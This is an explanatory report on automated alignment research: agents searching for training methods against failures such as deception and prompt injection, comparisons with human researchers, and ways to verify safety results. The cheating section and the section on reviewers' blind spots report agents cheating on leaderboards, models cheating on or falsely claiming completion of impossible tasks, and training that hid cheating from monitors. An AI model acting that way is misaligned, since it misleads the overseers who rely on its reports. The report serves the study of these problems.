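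The first version of the paper, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, gives the best score for each failure.

| Failure | What the model does | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a flaw in the measure of success | 96% |
| Deception | States under pressure what it knows to be false | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the data it is processing | 79% |
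| Jailbreaks | Complies with a disguised harmful request | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it should not | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions for an unneeded advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | 39% |
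| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

The figure for sycophancy is low partly because it is a geometric mean. The winning method closed 68% of the gap on one benchmark but much less on the others.

### Tests that the agents could not see

For each failure, Chen and colleagues kept one benchmark hidden from the agents. The prompt injection benchmark tested a model that uses software tools, which was a new setting. The power-seeking benchmark was a milder test because it used new games from a benchmark the agents already knew about. The top method on the leaderboard beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures. The gains also carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, though the largest had only 14 billion parameters.

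The researchers then ran automated audits with Petri, an open-source tool in which one AI model tries to make another misbehave. The trained models behaved better than the untrained ones for almost every failure and length of conversation. These results are better evidence than the hidden benchmark results because the researchers didn't use them to select methods, whereas they had used the benchmarks to choose which of the leading methods to audit.

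The results depended heavily on having several benchmarks. When a team of agents worked on prompt injection with only one benchmark, its best method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark and 2% on a second, but widened the gap by 12% on a third. Chen and colleagues repeated this with three teams working on jailbreaks, each with a different benchmark. Every team improved its score on its own benchmark, but the average change on benchmarks it had not worked on was close to zero.

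The researchers also audited methods lower on the leaderboard for two of the failures. Petri scores here run from 1 to 10, and lower scores are safer.

| Method | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom of the leaderboard | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| A tenth of the way up | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

A method with a middling benchmark score gave nearly all the benefit. On deception, the winning method did no better than the middling one, despite scoring much higher on the benchmark. Four methods for each of two failures are too few to tell whether the gains stop or only slow down, but the pattern is consistent with a ceiling on quality.

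### The cost to other abilities

A model that refuses every request would be safe but useless, so the evaluation also included tests of general knowledge, school mathematics and following instructions. A method was rejected if the trained model's 95% confidence interval on any of these tests lay entirely below the untrained model's.

This check only catches large losses. With 200 questions in a test, a score can fall by about 11 points before the method fails. Mathematics and general knowledge scores mostly held up, but the instruction-following score fell for all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Any single drop could be chance, but ten out of ten are hard to explain that way, even given that several failures shared the same untrained model.

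Anthropic writes in its summary of the experiment that the methods worked "without degrading capabilities", which is too strong. Chen and colleagues softened their own wording between versions of the paper. They now write that the methods "largely" preserve general capability, and they removed "reliably" from the title.

### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 people to propose training methods for the same benchmarks. Each had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year (2.5 years on average) and had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours per idea and submitted 30 ideas for seven of the failures. Chen's team implemented each idea and trained the model with it three times.

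The best AAR method beat the best human idea for all seven. It closed 67% of the gap on jailbreaks and 26% on sycophancy, while the best human idea closed 10% and 12%. On deception, the best AAR methods closed an average of 85% over several runs, while the average human idea closed 20%. The best human idea on deception came much closer to the AARs, and Anthropic puts their advantage over it at 20%.

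But the people had only one attempt and never saw a score, so they could not discover that a method had failed on one benchmark and fix it. One such failure sharply lowers the geometric mean. On reward hacking and social bias, every human idea scored zero. The agents had trouble with first attempts too. On social bias, they needed 6.7 hours to find any method that scored above zero and passed the capability check. On average, a team of five agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours, so the experiment is stronger evidence about the value of repeated trials than about who has better ideas.

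The AAR's result is also the best of about 150 scored methods, some of which scored high by luck. If all 150 methods really closed 50% of the gap, and each measurement had a random error with a standard deviation of 5 points, the highest score would be about 63%. The human score was the best of at most seven ideas, so it gained less from luck. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and do not treat the result as a direct comparison. They also note that researchers at leading AI companies might have produced better ideas.

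The researchers earned $150 an hour, while an AAR cost about $4 an hour in Claude usage charges. Five agents working for 48 hours therefore cost about $960, less than the $1,200 for one idea from a researcher who used all eight hours. The agents' figure excludes the cost of running experiments. Training 150 methods for half an hour each takes 75 GPU-hours, plus the time to score them.

With larger models, the experiments become the main expense. In another test, Chen and colleagues gave twelve agents eight GPUs each for a week to work on a model with 72 billion parameters. At $4 an hour each, the agents cost about $8,000. The roughly 16,000 GPU-hours available to them would cost $32,000 at an assumed price of $2 an hour.

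### Do the agents need human ideas?

In another 30 runs, the AARs started from one of the human ideas and were told to implement it faithfully, then improve or replace it. These runs did about as well as 30 runs in which the AARs chose their own direction. Chen and colleagues conclude that current AARs may not need guidance from experienced researchers.

The experiment shows only that one more idea from a person added little when people had already contributed a lot. All the agents had read a survey of human research, so even the unguided runs drew heavily on human ideas. People had also chosen the failures, selected and validated the benchmarks, and written the rules.

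### Training an early version of Claude Opus 4.8

Most of the experiment used strong agents to train much weaker models, but a developer that wanted AI to help align its next model would need a weaker agent to train a stronger model. Chen and colleagues therefore had Claude Sonnet 5 work on the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8, using an early version that had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training.

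The agent worked on all ten failures at once, and its score came from Petri audits instead of benchmarks. It could only create training data, not change the training method. The evaluation rejected any attempt that made one of the failures significantly worse, made the model refuse more harmless requests, or made it more likely to notice it was being tested.

In about 60 hours, the agent tried more than 50 solutions. The best closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 72% for the Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. This solution used about 2,400 training examples, built from simple templates and public datasets. Training for Llama 2-Chat, an open model from 2023, used over 1.4 million human judgements.

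This is the most impressive result of the two experiments, but also one of the hardest to interpret. The agent was working to improve results on the same audit that produced the 65%, whereas Anthropic's full training has to address many behaviours the audit does not cover. The early version had also received some training on alignment data. Nobody has tested whether the improvement would last through the long reinforcement learning used to make models better at other tasks. The result shows that an agent can quickly correct known, measurable faults in a slightly stronger model, but not that 2,400 examples could replace the usual training.

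The runs on larger open models show how such a score can mislead. On a model with 32 billion parameters, the best acceptable method scored 21.6 on a combined safety measure covering ten kinds of harm. Another method scored 48.0, but the evaluation rejected it because the model had begun to refuse harmless requests. Of the 73 rejected methods in that run, 69 had this fault. If the researchers had not thought to check for these refusals, the agents would have delivered a less helpful model with a high safety score.

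### How far the agents went beyond known techniques

The agents mostly used the method that dominated the literature on each failure. On sycophancy, 98% of their proposals trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, a variation on a technique published in 2023. On power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. The agents could change methods in response to their scores. On jailbreaks and on concealing uncertainty, they started by training the model to imitate good answers and switched to preference optimisation about halfway through.

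The agents therefore spent little of their effort choosing a technique and most of it adapting one, the step that also took the longest in several historical cases. The winning method for deception is an example of this adaptation. At their core, the best human idea and the best AAR idea both trained the model to give the same answer under pressure that it would give without pressure. But the agent noticed that a model that learns to resist a false statement in its instructions might learn to contradict every statement. So it built pairs of examples that were identical except that one contained a true statement, such as the right capital of Australia, and the other a false one. The model had to accept the true statement and correct the false one, and it could only tell the examples apart by whether the statement was true.

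Chen and colleagues also measured how much combining techniques can add. They repeated the search on sycophancy but restricted what the agents could use.

| Techniques allowed | Best score |
|---|---|
| Imitating example answers, any data | 4.5% |
| Imitating example answers, public data only | 6.0% |
| Imitation plus self-distillation, any data | 18.7% |
| No restriction | 26.4% |

In self-distillation, the model learns to match the probabilities that a copy of itself assigns to each possible answer. When the agents had no restrictions, they added activation steering, which shifts a model's internal activity in a chosen direction while it writes. They steered the copy away from sycophancy, which made it a better teacher. The best method combined these two known techniques. Each search ran only once, so the small difference between the first two rows means little, but the other gaps are large.

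It is less clear whether the literature survey was essential. In sycophancy runs without internet access, agents reached 29.4% with a survey and 20.7% without one. Removing the shared forum lowered the score from 23.3% to 17.1%. These are also single runs, and Chen and colleagues report that repeated runs under the same conditions differed by more than these gaps. The agents without a survey could still draw on whatever Claude had learned about the subject in training.

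To test less conventional ideas, the researchers ran two searches in which agents could only try methods that an AI judge found surprising. On a novelty scale from 1 to 100, the winning method's score rose from 39 to 64 for sycophancy and from 42 to 66 for power seeking. The human ideas for these failures scored 36 and 41. Benchmark results improved for sycophancy and stayed about the same for power seeking. In the Petri audits, however, the new power-seeking method produced a much safer model than the conventional one, while the new sycophancy method did worse than its conventional counterpart and barely improved on the untrained model. With only one run for each failure, we can only say that requiring novelty sometimes leads to a better method, and that the benchmark scores did not identify the case in which it did.

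The two experiments had different results on whether diversity helps. In April, different starting directions kept the agents' approaches different and led to better results. In August, Chen and colleagues gave five agents working on jailbreaks five different human ideas, and repeated this seven times. The entropy of their methods began at 1.9 bits, compared with 1.5 for teams that shared one idea, but the difference disappeared within about 20 methods. By the second half of the runs, all teams were near 0.4 bits, and the teams with five ideas did no better than the others. Across all ten failures, scores kept rising while diversity stayed flat or declined slightly.

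One possible reason is that published research already contained a good approach to jailbreaks but not to weak-to-strong supervision, so agents working on jailbreaks lost little by converging on the same approach. The newer Claude model or the shared survey could also explain the difference, and no experiment has separated these causes. If the first explanation is right, variety is most useful on problems where the standard techniques fail.

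### Cheating

After the August runs, Chen and colleagues used a monitoring model to search the agents' records, including their written reasoning, for attempts to cheat. It flagged 39 of 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. One of these had reached the top three on its leaderboard, but none was among the methods the researchers reported, so the detected cheating did not affect the main results.

The true share could be higher, since the monitor counts only the cases it detects. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of them, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such intentions in its reasoning, though future models may not. Both experiments show that a method needs to be tested on data not used in the search.

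### Later work

Anthropic has released the code for both experiments, so other groups can repeat them. Two papers from October 2026 are relevant to the results, but neither is a replication.

*Athanor* (2026) describes another system of agents that researches post-training, the stage in which developers shape a model's behaviour. It similarly concludes that anyone with enough computing power and an automatic way to score a behaviour may soon be able to have agents train a model for it. This applies to any behaviour, so the same kind of system can make a model more capable as easily as more honest.

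*Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) qualifies the finding that agents do not need human direction, because people still played a pivotal part in directing its research agents, above all in coming up with ideas. Its agents had to create benchmarks, which people did in Anthropic's August experiment, so the two findings are compatible. Agents may need little help to find a training method once good benchmarks exist, but much more help to decide what the benchmarks should measure. *Aligning Autoresearch* also introduces a test of whether agents can find where the score in a piece of research has been gamed, and current agents do not do this well enough.

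## Alignment problems whose solutions are hard to check

Anthropic's agents could search for training methods because people had picked failures that a benchmark could measure. Many open alignment problems have no such benchmark. The AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has published a research agenda in several parts, and its questions vary greatly in how anyone could check the answers.

### Four ways to check an attempt

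| Check | One problem | Another problem |
|---|---|---|
| Proof | Can the overseer in a debate protocol manage with less computation? | Are there functions that are easy to protect against hidden triggers but hard to learn? |
| Trusted measurement | Remove a hidden trigger that researchers planted | Resist jailbreaks that researchers kept out of training |
| Proxy | Find a statistic that rises when a model conceals a goal | Build a lie detector on today's models for use on later ones |
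| Judgement only | What should "honest" mean in a theorem about debate? | Are two pieces of evidence really independent? |

Both proof problems come from UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory*. In prover-estimator debate, the amount of computation the estimator needs depends on several features of the argument, including its depth and the number of branches at each step. UK AISI wants someone to remove one of these factors from the bound on computation or show that the bound is already as low as possible. The other problem is about backdoors, which are changes that make a model misbehave only when it receives a particular trigger. Theorists are looking for a natural class of functions that a fast program can defend against backdoors but that no fast program can learn from examples. An agent could submit a proof with its answer to either problem, and software could check the proof.

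UK AISI's *Learning Theory* describes the two measurement problems. If researchers poison the training data to create a backdoor, they know the trigger and can test whether a new training method removed its effect. They can also count how many unfamiliar jailbreaks still work. These measurements are trustworthy for the cases tested, but they are only proxies for how well the method works on a backdoor nobody knows about.

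The same part of the agenda proposes a "deceptive-goal indicator", a statistic that correlates with an objective the model is hiding. Researchers could calibrate it on models they had trained to hide a goal, but a goal that arose on its own might leave different traces. Lie detectors have a similar weakness. UK AISI's *Interpretability* includes the question of how to argue that a technique developed on current models will work on future ones.

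The problem of defining honesty arises because the existing theorems about prover-estimator debate guarantee correct claims only when debate can establish an answer. For other questions, UK AISI would like a weaker guarantee, that the model gives its best guess. Its first suggestion is roughly that a model is honest if no simple computation can tell its correct answers from its incorrect ones much better than chance. Mathematicians can prove theorems about this definition, but they can't prove that it captures what people mean by honesty.

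Research on one question often needs all four checks. To study honesty, for example, researchers must choose a definition, prove that a protocol achieves it, measure whether trained models meet the theorem's assumptions, and decide what the measurements imply for a more capable model. Software can make the proof almost perfectly reliable, but it doesn't make the other three steps more reliable.

### How good a checker mass matching needs

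Suppose that 100 of 100,000 pairings of a technique with a problem work. The table shows what different checkers would return.

| Working pairings caught | Useless pairings passed | True results | False results | Share that is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 90 | 999 | 8% |
| 100% | 1% | 100 | 999 | 9% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| 90% | 0.01% | 90 | 10 | 90% |

Catching every working pairing hardly helps, because most of the pairings that pass the check are among the 99,900 useless ones. Before the check, the odds that a given pairing works are 1 to 999. Passing the check multiplies these odds by c/f, where c is the share of working pairings that pass and f is the share of useless pairings that pass. If c is 90%, f must be below about 0.09% for most of the pairings that pass to be working ones.

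Repeated attempts increase the number of false results. If an agent makes ten different attempts at each pairing, and each attempt at a useless pairing has an independent 1% chance of passing, then about 9.6% of the useless pairings will pass at least once. That is about 9,550 false results instead of 999. A proof checker like Lean doesn't have this problem, because a false statement stays unprovable however often an agent tries.

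A checker's reliability is also hard to measure. To be 95% confident that it passes fewer than 1% of useless pairings, a tester must give it about 300 known failures and see it reject all of them. For 0.01%, the tester needs about 30,000. Researchers could perhaps train thousands of small models with planted backdoors, but nobody has thousands of safety arguments, known to be wrong, about advanced models.

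A second checker can help a great deal if it makes different mistakes from the first. Two independent checkers with the rates in the table's first row would both accept 81 true results and about 10 false ones. If the second instead accepted 30% of the useless pairings that the first had wrongly accepted, about 300 false results would remain.

This is part of the reasoning behind Resolution, a nonprofit that researchers from UK AISI and the research group Timaeus announced in June 2026. Its founders want to filter automated research with both theory and experiments, because each will catch some false progress that the other misses. They don't expect proofs to be enough, because their theories will be simplified models of real AI systems and an experiment could always add confidence.

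### What a formal statement can leave out

Proofs are the easiest results to check, which is a reason to turn as many alignment problems as possible into theorems. UK AISI expects that many of the gaps in today's safety arguments can become well-defined problems in existing fields such as theoretical computer science, and it wants to pay specialists in those fields to work on them. AI systems that prove open conjectures in Lean could work on these problems too, but only after someone has translated them into formal statements.

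In 2026, an independent researcher reduced each open problem in alignment, such as how to keep an AI system open to correction, to a statement that is either true or false, and worked with an AI model to write versions in Lean. The part on debate represents a claim as a tree of simpler claims joined by "and", "or" and "not". Its theorem is that the debate gives the right answer if the judge evaluates all the simple claims correctly and both debaters play perfectly.

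The proof is valid, but a critic who read the code pointed out that such a judge doesn't need a debate. A judge who can evaluate A, B and C can work out "A and (B or C)" alone. The original theory is about trees that are much too large for a judge to work through alone, like all possible continuations of a board game. The Lean statement set no limit on the judge's time, so it left out the reason for having debaters.

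The critic also found that a theorem that looked like a general result about a judge's errors covered only one example, in which both the judge and the verdict were wrong. Another theorem had "debate" in its name but only compared some whole numbers. The researcher accepted these criticisms and explained that the code imports the main 2018 theorem on debate without deriving it. The statements connecting the open problems are axioms, which Lean accepts without proof, and the researcher regards them as hypotheses for others to check. After further feedback, the researcher dropped the idea that one of the problems might offer a way around five others.

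Specialists also leave things out, but a careful formalisation states what is missing. For example, one mistake at a fragile step in an argument can invalidate everything that follows. UK AISI warns that the theorems on prover-estimator debate assume everyone already knows the answer at such steps, which is unrealistic for debates in ordinary language. Resolution's founders suggest that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics. As in the mathematical sweeps, experts would have to review each formal statement and know the original problem well enough to notice what the statement omits.

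### From proxies to a safety assessment

Bowkis and colleagues imagine automated alignment research as a series of AI agents, in which each generation helps people find out whether the next is safe. Each round is meant to produce an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the new agent is not scheming. Developers need this estimate to be calibrated, so that if they assigned a 1% risk of scheming to each of a hundred agents, about one of them would be scheming.

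Bowkis and colleagues are concerned with research that looks convincing but is wrong. They assume that the agents doing the research are not sabotaging it. They also set aside cases where the agents find no solution, because the developer would then at least know about the failure.

Alignment researchers rely on proxies much more than capabilities researchers, who can usually measure what they want to improve. A proxy can stop working once developers train on it. Carlsmith cites a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues, who trained a model not to express bad intentions in its written reasoning. The training hid the model's cheating but did not remove it, so anyone who measured only the share of reasoning with bad intentions would have wrongly concluded that the training had worked.

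Measurement can replace some of the judgement. A reader of Bowkis and colleagues who works on verifying physical AI systems recommends coverage-driven verification, a method from engineering. Testers list the relevant features of a situation, count how many combinations they have tried, and record the behaviour in each. For instance, 20 kinds of task, ten levels of access and five kinds of oversight give 1,000 combinations, and a report could state that testers had covered 870 of them. An agent can try the combinations and record the behaviour, and when it finds a failure, the testers can add a permanent check for it.

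The engineer does not think this solves the whole problem. The grid may lack a feature nobody thought of, and coverage doesn't show whether the proxy is related to alignment. The engineer thinks the part that is hard to measure is narrower than Bowkis and colleagues suggest, and consists mainly of cases where a system behaves differently because somebody is measuring it. Those cases matter most for judging whether a model is scheming.

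### Errors that reviewers don't find

Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons to expect that AI agents' research mistakes will be harder to find than people's.

- Developers train agents on human approval. On tasks where people judge badly, this training favours work that looks right, so the errors that remain are the ones reviewers tend to miss.
- Agents make mistakes that people would not think to look for. An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model under test what the test is for.
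- Agents produce so much work that reviewers have to hurry.
- Some arguments about very capable systems may rely on concepts that people can't follow.

Current models misreport their work when a task is hard enough. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests from spring 2026 in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed such a task in 29% of samples. Reviewers can catch most of these cases because they know the task is impossible, but they don't have that information about a research question.

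Jacob Pfau, who worked on the paper with Bowkis, doubts that the parts of a project that need judgement can be separated out so that people check only those. An agent writing code for an experiment makes dozens of small decisions, such as what to plot and which patterns are interesting enough to report. If a project contains 50 such decisions and the agent gets each one right 99% of the time, about 40% of projects contain at least one bad decision. Most of the bad decisions will be harmless, but the reviewer doesn't know which ones are harmful.

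The errors could multiply if agents also define the measures of success. In Anthropic's weak-to-strong experiment, people defined the score. When an agent defines it, a flaw in the definition affects all later work that tries to raise that score.

Another reader of Bowkis and colleagues thinks the main harm would be lost productivity rather than false confidence. People who know that some AI-generated research is bad will trust all of it less, so millions of papers by AI agents might change their minds only as much as thousands of papers by people. Cautious researchers do seem to behave this way. But trusting all the papers less protects researchers only if they lower their trust enough, and they have no reliable way to check how much is enough. It also works badly when errors are spread unevenly across the papers.

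### Ten tests with one flaw

Suppose ten tests look for the same fault in a model, and each one misses it one time in five. If the tests are independent, the probability that all ten miss it is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. Now suppose there is a 5% chance that all the tests share a flaw that makes them miss the fault. The probability becomes

- 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2¹⁰ ≈ 5%.

If a testing method has a 5% chance of a fatal flaw, adding a hundred more tests that use it still leaves a 5% chance that every test misses a fault. Using two methods is much better. If five tests use one method and five use another, and each method has an independent 5% chance of a fatal flaw, the chance that all ten tests miss the fault is about 0.25%.

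The shared flaw can come from the agents, the reviewers or the research process. Copies of one model have the same training data and weights. Human reviewers have limited attention and the same cognitive biases, which UK AISI's *Cognitive Science* lists among the causes of systematic error in supervision. Research papers can share a method or a theory, as in the earlier example of ten reassuring papers that rested on one assumption. If nine judges are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 98% of the time. But if a tenth of the questions mislead all nine, the majority is right at most 90% of the time, even after adding more judges who are misled by the same questions.

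Pfau argues that science has been trustworthy more because different groups make different mistakes and criticise each other than because individual scientists have good judgement. A field would lose much of this protection if one model, or a few closely related ones, did most of its research. Using models from several developers would restore some of it, though how much depends on how similar their training is.

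Comparing papers two at a time can miss dependence among their errors. For example, three papers might each be as likely to be wrong as right, with four equally likely cases: only the first is wrong, only the second, only the third, or all three. Learning whether one paper is wrong does not change the probability that any other single paper is wrong, so each pair is independent. Yet all three are wrong a quarter of the time, twice as often as they would be if all three were independent.

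Estimates of dependence based on past data can fail when conditions change. A third reader of Bowkis and colleagues gives the example of the models that banks used before 2008 to price bundles of loans. Analysts estimated the correlation between defaults using data from a period when house prices only rose. Their calculations were sound for that period but failed when prices fell. Tests on current AI models could mislead in the same way if a future model has abilities that current ones lack.

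A developer could avoid combining hundreds of papers by having an agent select the few most important ones. This makes the dependence easier to analyse, but the developer then has to trust the agent's selection. Bowkis and colleagues suggest a variation in which an agent carries out a small number of new studies that capture the findings of a large body of research. A second agent reads only these studies and tries to predict the conclusions of the original papers, and the accuracy of its predictions serves as a score for the new studies. The score helps find a good summary, but a perfect summary of mistaken research would also get a perfect score.

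### Learning from mistakes

Physicists eventually corrected their mistake about the aether because they could run decisive experiments. Psychologists find such corrections harder, and alignment researchers may learn that a safety assessment was wrong only from a catastrophe.

Charlie Griffin, a colleague of Bowkis at UK AISI, explains this as a trade-off between direct and safe feedback in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (2026). Giving a new drug to patients shows directly whether it works, but it may kill them. Testing the drug in a petri dish is safe but may not predict its effect in people. In many fields, researchers can move gradually from safe tests to direct ones. For example, a developer training an AI to make money could have it trade with imaginary money, then trade with real money, and finally run a company. Each stage is riskier and more informative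 than the last, but the developer can try again even if the company fails.

Griffin points out that this also helps with tasks that can't be scored directly. A document about company culture is hard to grade, but its effects may eventually appear in profits. Similarly, a vague idea about how to improve an AI system eventually leads to a better or worse benchmark result. The corresponding final test of whether a system more capable than people is aligned would be to deploy it and see whether it causes a disaster.

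Griffin considers whether there are useful stages in between a central question for automated alignment research. The answer depends partly on how smoothly AI systems improve. If each model resembles the one before, a safety method that is starting to fail may cause small, recoverable incidents before serious ones. If an important ability appears suddenly, or a model hides its aims until it can act on them, earlier experience is much less informative. The disagreement is therefore as much about future AI systems as about research methods, and experiments on current systems can only partly settle it.

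### Carlsmith's case for starting with experiments

Carlsmith is more hopeful, because he thinks that much alignment research resembles ordinary science. He distinguishes three kinds of work by how people evaluate it. They judge the first by whether a number goes up or down. In the second, which he calls normal science, they interpret experiments and check predictions or mathematics. In the third, conceptual research, they can only think and argue, as in philosophy or long-range forecasting. Carlsmith would not call relativity conceptual research, even though it was a great conceptual advance, because physicists could test it.

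People have evaluated normal science well but have done poorly with conceptual research, where disagreements last for generations. Many alignment experiments are normal science, and they have advantages over biology experiments because researchers can look inside a model, change it and rerun tests at computer speed. Carlsmith proposes automating this experimental work first and using the results to make conceptual work easier to check. He thinks people may be able to build an AI system that matches the best human experts at alignment research without relying on any major conceptual advance they cannot test. That system could then help with the harder questions.

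His argument also depends on a distinction between evaluating a result and evaluating the process that produced it. A reader who can't follow a textbook on string theory can still consider its authors' reputations and whether other physicists reviewed it. Most evaluations combine the two. A detective may believe a suspect's detailed alibi partly because the suspect seems incapable of inventing it, so the same alibi from a superintelligent suspect would be much weaker evidence.

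For an AI agent, evaluating the process means observing how it behaves on tasks people can check and predicting how it will behave on tasks they can't. Suppose people can grade physics problems at difficulty levels 1 and 2 but not at level 3. They can train the agent on level 1 and test it on level 2. If it still performs well, they have some evidence that it will also perform well on level 3. Weak-to-strong experiments study this kind of generalization.

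Bowkis and colleagues reply that nobody can measure the last step directly. They give the example of an agent trained to predict the outcomes of existing honesty tests, in the hope that it learns to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest. If the existing tests don't measure honesty well, the agent can become excellent at predicting their outcomes without learning what it needs to design that experiment. The two positions are fairly close, because Carlsmith also wants a better understanding of how training generalises, and his method assumes that the agent isn't deliberately behaving well on the easier tasks.

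They differ more over how bad the remaining errors would be. Carlsmith takes some comfort from companies having strong reasons to solve the same evaluation problems in medicine, business and AI development, but he adds that the solutions might come too late for alignment and that errors elsewhere usually do less harm. A reader replying to *Can we safely automate alignment research?* argues that progress in capabilities eventually shows up in revenue or in the production of chips and electricity, whereas people have to rely on their own fallible judgement to decide whether a system is aligned. The reader concludes that alignment research may be harder to automate, and that no amount of effort could change this. In another exchange, Carlsmith agreed that ease of verification is what ultimately matters, but he wants to know what makes work easy or hard to verify. Asking this seems more useful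 for organising research, because it allows people to move a problem from one kind of check to another.

### Checking with the help of AI

Scalable oversight would address the cause of the problem by improving people's judgement. Bowkis and colleagues argue that methods that break a question into smaller ones face the difficulty of combining correlated answers, and that some of the smaller questions still need judgement. An example is how much evidence an experiment on a deliberately misaligned model provides about whether the next agent is scheming. Breaking up the question is still worthwhile if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but nobody knows how often this is true in alignment research.

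As an example of the limits of AI-assisted evaluation, Carlsmith says that a large team of untrained online workers probably could not evaluate new research in string theory, even if AI systems divided it into small tasks and debated every point. But he notes that the immediate goal is only to evaluate research at the level of the best human experts. An overseer needs much less help with that than with evaluating the work of a superintelligence.

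The theorems about debate have practical limits. They typically guarantee that a model will be honest in all but a small share ε of cases. With ε = 0.1%, a system that makes a million decisions could still be dishonest in 1,000 of them, and UK AISI lists as an open problem how to restrict what a system can do in those cases. The guarantees also apply only if training reaches an equilibrium, a state in which neither debater can gain by changing its strategy.

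Experiments can show whether an oversight method helps people make better judgements. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using tasks that experts find easy to evaluate and other people find hard. Non-experts evaluate them using the method, and their answers are compared with the experts'. Carlsmith describes a version in which physicists from other specialities use AI to reproduce recent results in string theory that the AI did not see in training. For philosophy, where there are few agreed answers, he suggests planting subtle mistakes in arguments and checking whether people who missed them unaided can find them with AI help. Bowkis and colleagues also suggest having one team hide errors in a collection of research papers and another search for them. These experiments give clear results even though they test help with tasks that are hard to judge, and agents could run many of them in parallel.

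Pfau tested a set-up in which one model criticises a proposed solution and another answers the criticism before a judge gives a score. It beat simple majority voting by about 20 percentage points. Most of the benefit from extra samples came from averaging over several ordinary criticisms. Selecting the strongest critic had little effect except in one coding test, although the idea behind debate suggests that the gain comes from finding the strongest possible criticism. The method therefore worked mostly by reducing random error, and averaging can't remove an error that all the samples share.

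Such tests are easiest while people still know the right answers. In the June 2026 interview *Geoffrey Irving on how to solve alignment*, Irving, now Resolution's chief scientist, says that until models surpass human intelligence, people can usually tell whether a model's work is good and correct its mistakes. After that, he expects models to increasingly supply the feedback that trains their successors. He thinks the AI companies' plans might still work then, but he knows of no strong argument that they will.

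## How much faster alignment research could go

In 2026, measurements of how much AI speeds up AI research ranged from less than 2 to more than 50. Much of the spread comes from measuring different things. For alignment, it helps to keep three quantities apart:

- results per year, the number of questions that researchers answer
- time to a needed result, which is how long it takes to answer one particular question that a developer must settle
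- relative progress, the speed-up of alignment research divided by the speed-up of capabilities research.

AI agents can increase the number of alignment results while hardly speeding up the answer to a particular question, and alignment research can still lose ground relative to capabilities research. Suppose a developer needs to know whether the effects of training against deception last through the long reinforcement learning that follows. Finding a training method takes three months, training and testing the model takes six, and judging the evidence takes three. If agents search for the method 50 times as fast, that step takes about two days, and the developer gets the answer in about nine months instead of twelve, or 1.3 times as fast. The same agents may meanwhile produce ten times as many results on other questions. If they also double the speed of capabilities research, progress on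 the developer's question relative to capabilities falls by a third.

### The bottleneck formula

Let a project take one unit of time. AI speeds up a share f of the work by a factor s and leaves the rest alone. The rest still takes 1 − f, and the accelerated part takes f/s. The speed-up of the whole project is the old time divided by the new time:

- S = 1/((1 − f) + f/s)

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much extra processors speed up a program. In the deception example, f is 0.25 and s is 50, so S is 1.3.

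| Share accelerated (f) | s = 10 | s = 50 | Unlimited s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 0.6 | 2.2 | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 8.5 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 9.2 | 34 | 100 |

If AI accelerates 60% of the work, even infinitely fast agents can speed up research by at most a factor of 2.5. Once the speed-up reaches 2.4, making the agents faster adds little, but raising the share of work they accelerate from 60% to 90% increases the speed-up to 8.5.

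Suppose the other 40% consists of four equal parts: posing the problem, building a way to measure success, waiting for long experiments and judging the evidence. If AI also speeds up one of them 50-fold, S rises from 2.4 to 3.2. Speeding up a second part as well raises S to 4.6, and a third raises it to 8.5. Each part adds more to S than the one before, so early progress can look disappointing.

### What the remaining tasks need

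Posing problems requires judgement about what matters. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes a test of a small part of this judgement, using 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher had gone off on a detour. Claude models saw the session up to that point and proposed a next step. Another Claude model, which was shown how the session ended, then compared the proposal with what the researcher did. The best model of November 2025 beat the human choice 51% of the time, and the best of April 2026 beat it 64% of the time. Anthropic had picked moments where the person chose badly, so these figures don't show that Claude has better judgement than its users. The improvement over five months is more informative. But choosing the next step in a session, such as when working out why a training run keeps crashing, is still far from deciding which alignment problem deserves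 a year of work.

The best evidence on creating measurements comes from *Aligning Autoresearch*, an October 2026 study of human and agent co-research by a team from Meta and several universities. In the study, a Meta model called Muse Spark 1.1 created benchmarks for AI research agents. The model chose what to measure, wrote ten tasks with reference solutions and grading rules, and had other AI models attempt them. AI judges then checked whether the tasks were valid and solvable. The model used the scores and criticism to revise its benchmark over ten rounds, aiming for tasks that were hard but fair.

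The researchers varied how much direction a person gave. One of the benchmarks, Rebuttal Bench, tests whether an AI can tell if a paper's authors have answered a reviewer's objection. Another, Graveyard Bench, tests whether an AI avoids proposing ideas that earlier researchers tried and abandoned. The table gives the scores of Claude Opus 5, which took no part in the revisions. A lower score means a harder benchmark.

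| Human direction | Benchmark | Score of Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | Chosen by the agent | 98.0 |
| One sentence | Rebuttal Bench | 83.1 |
| Detailed instructions and selected sources | Rebuttal Bench | 65.9 |
| One sentence | Graveyard Bench | 90.7 |
| Detailed instructions and selected sources | Graveyard Bench | 84.4 |

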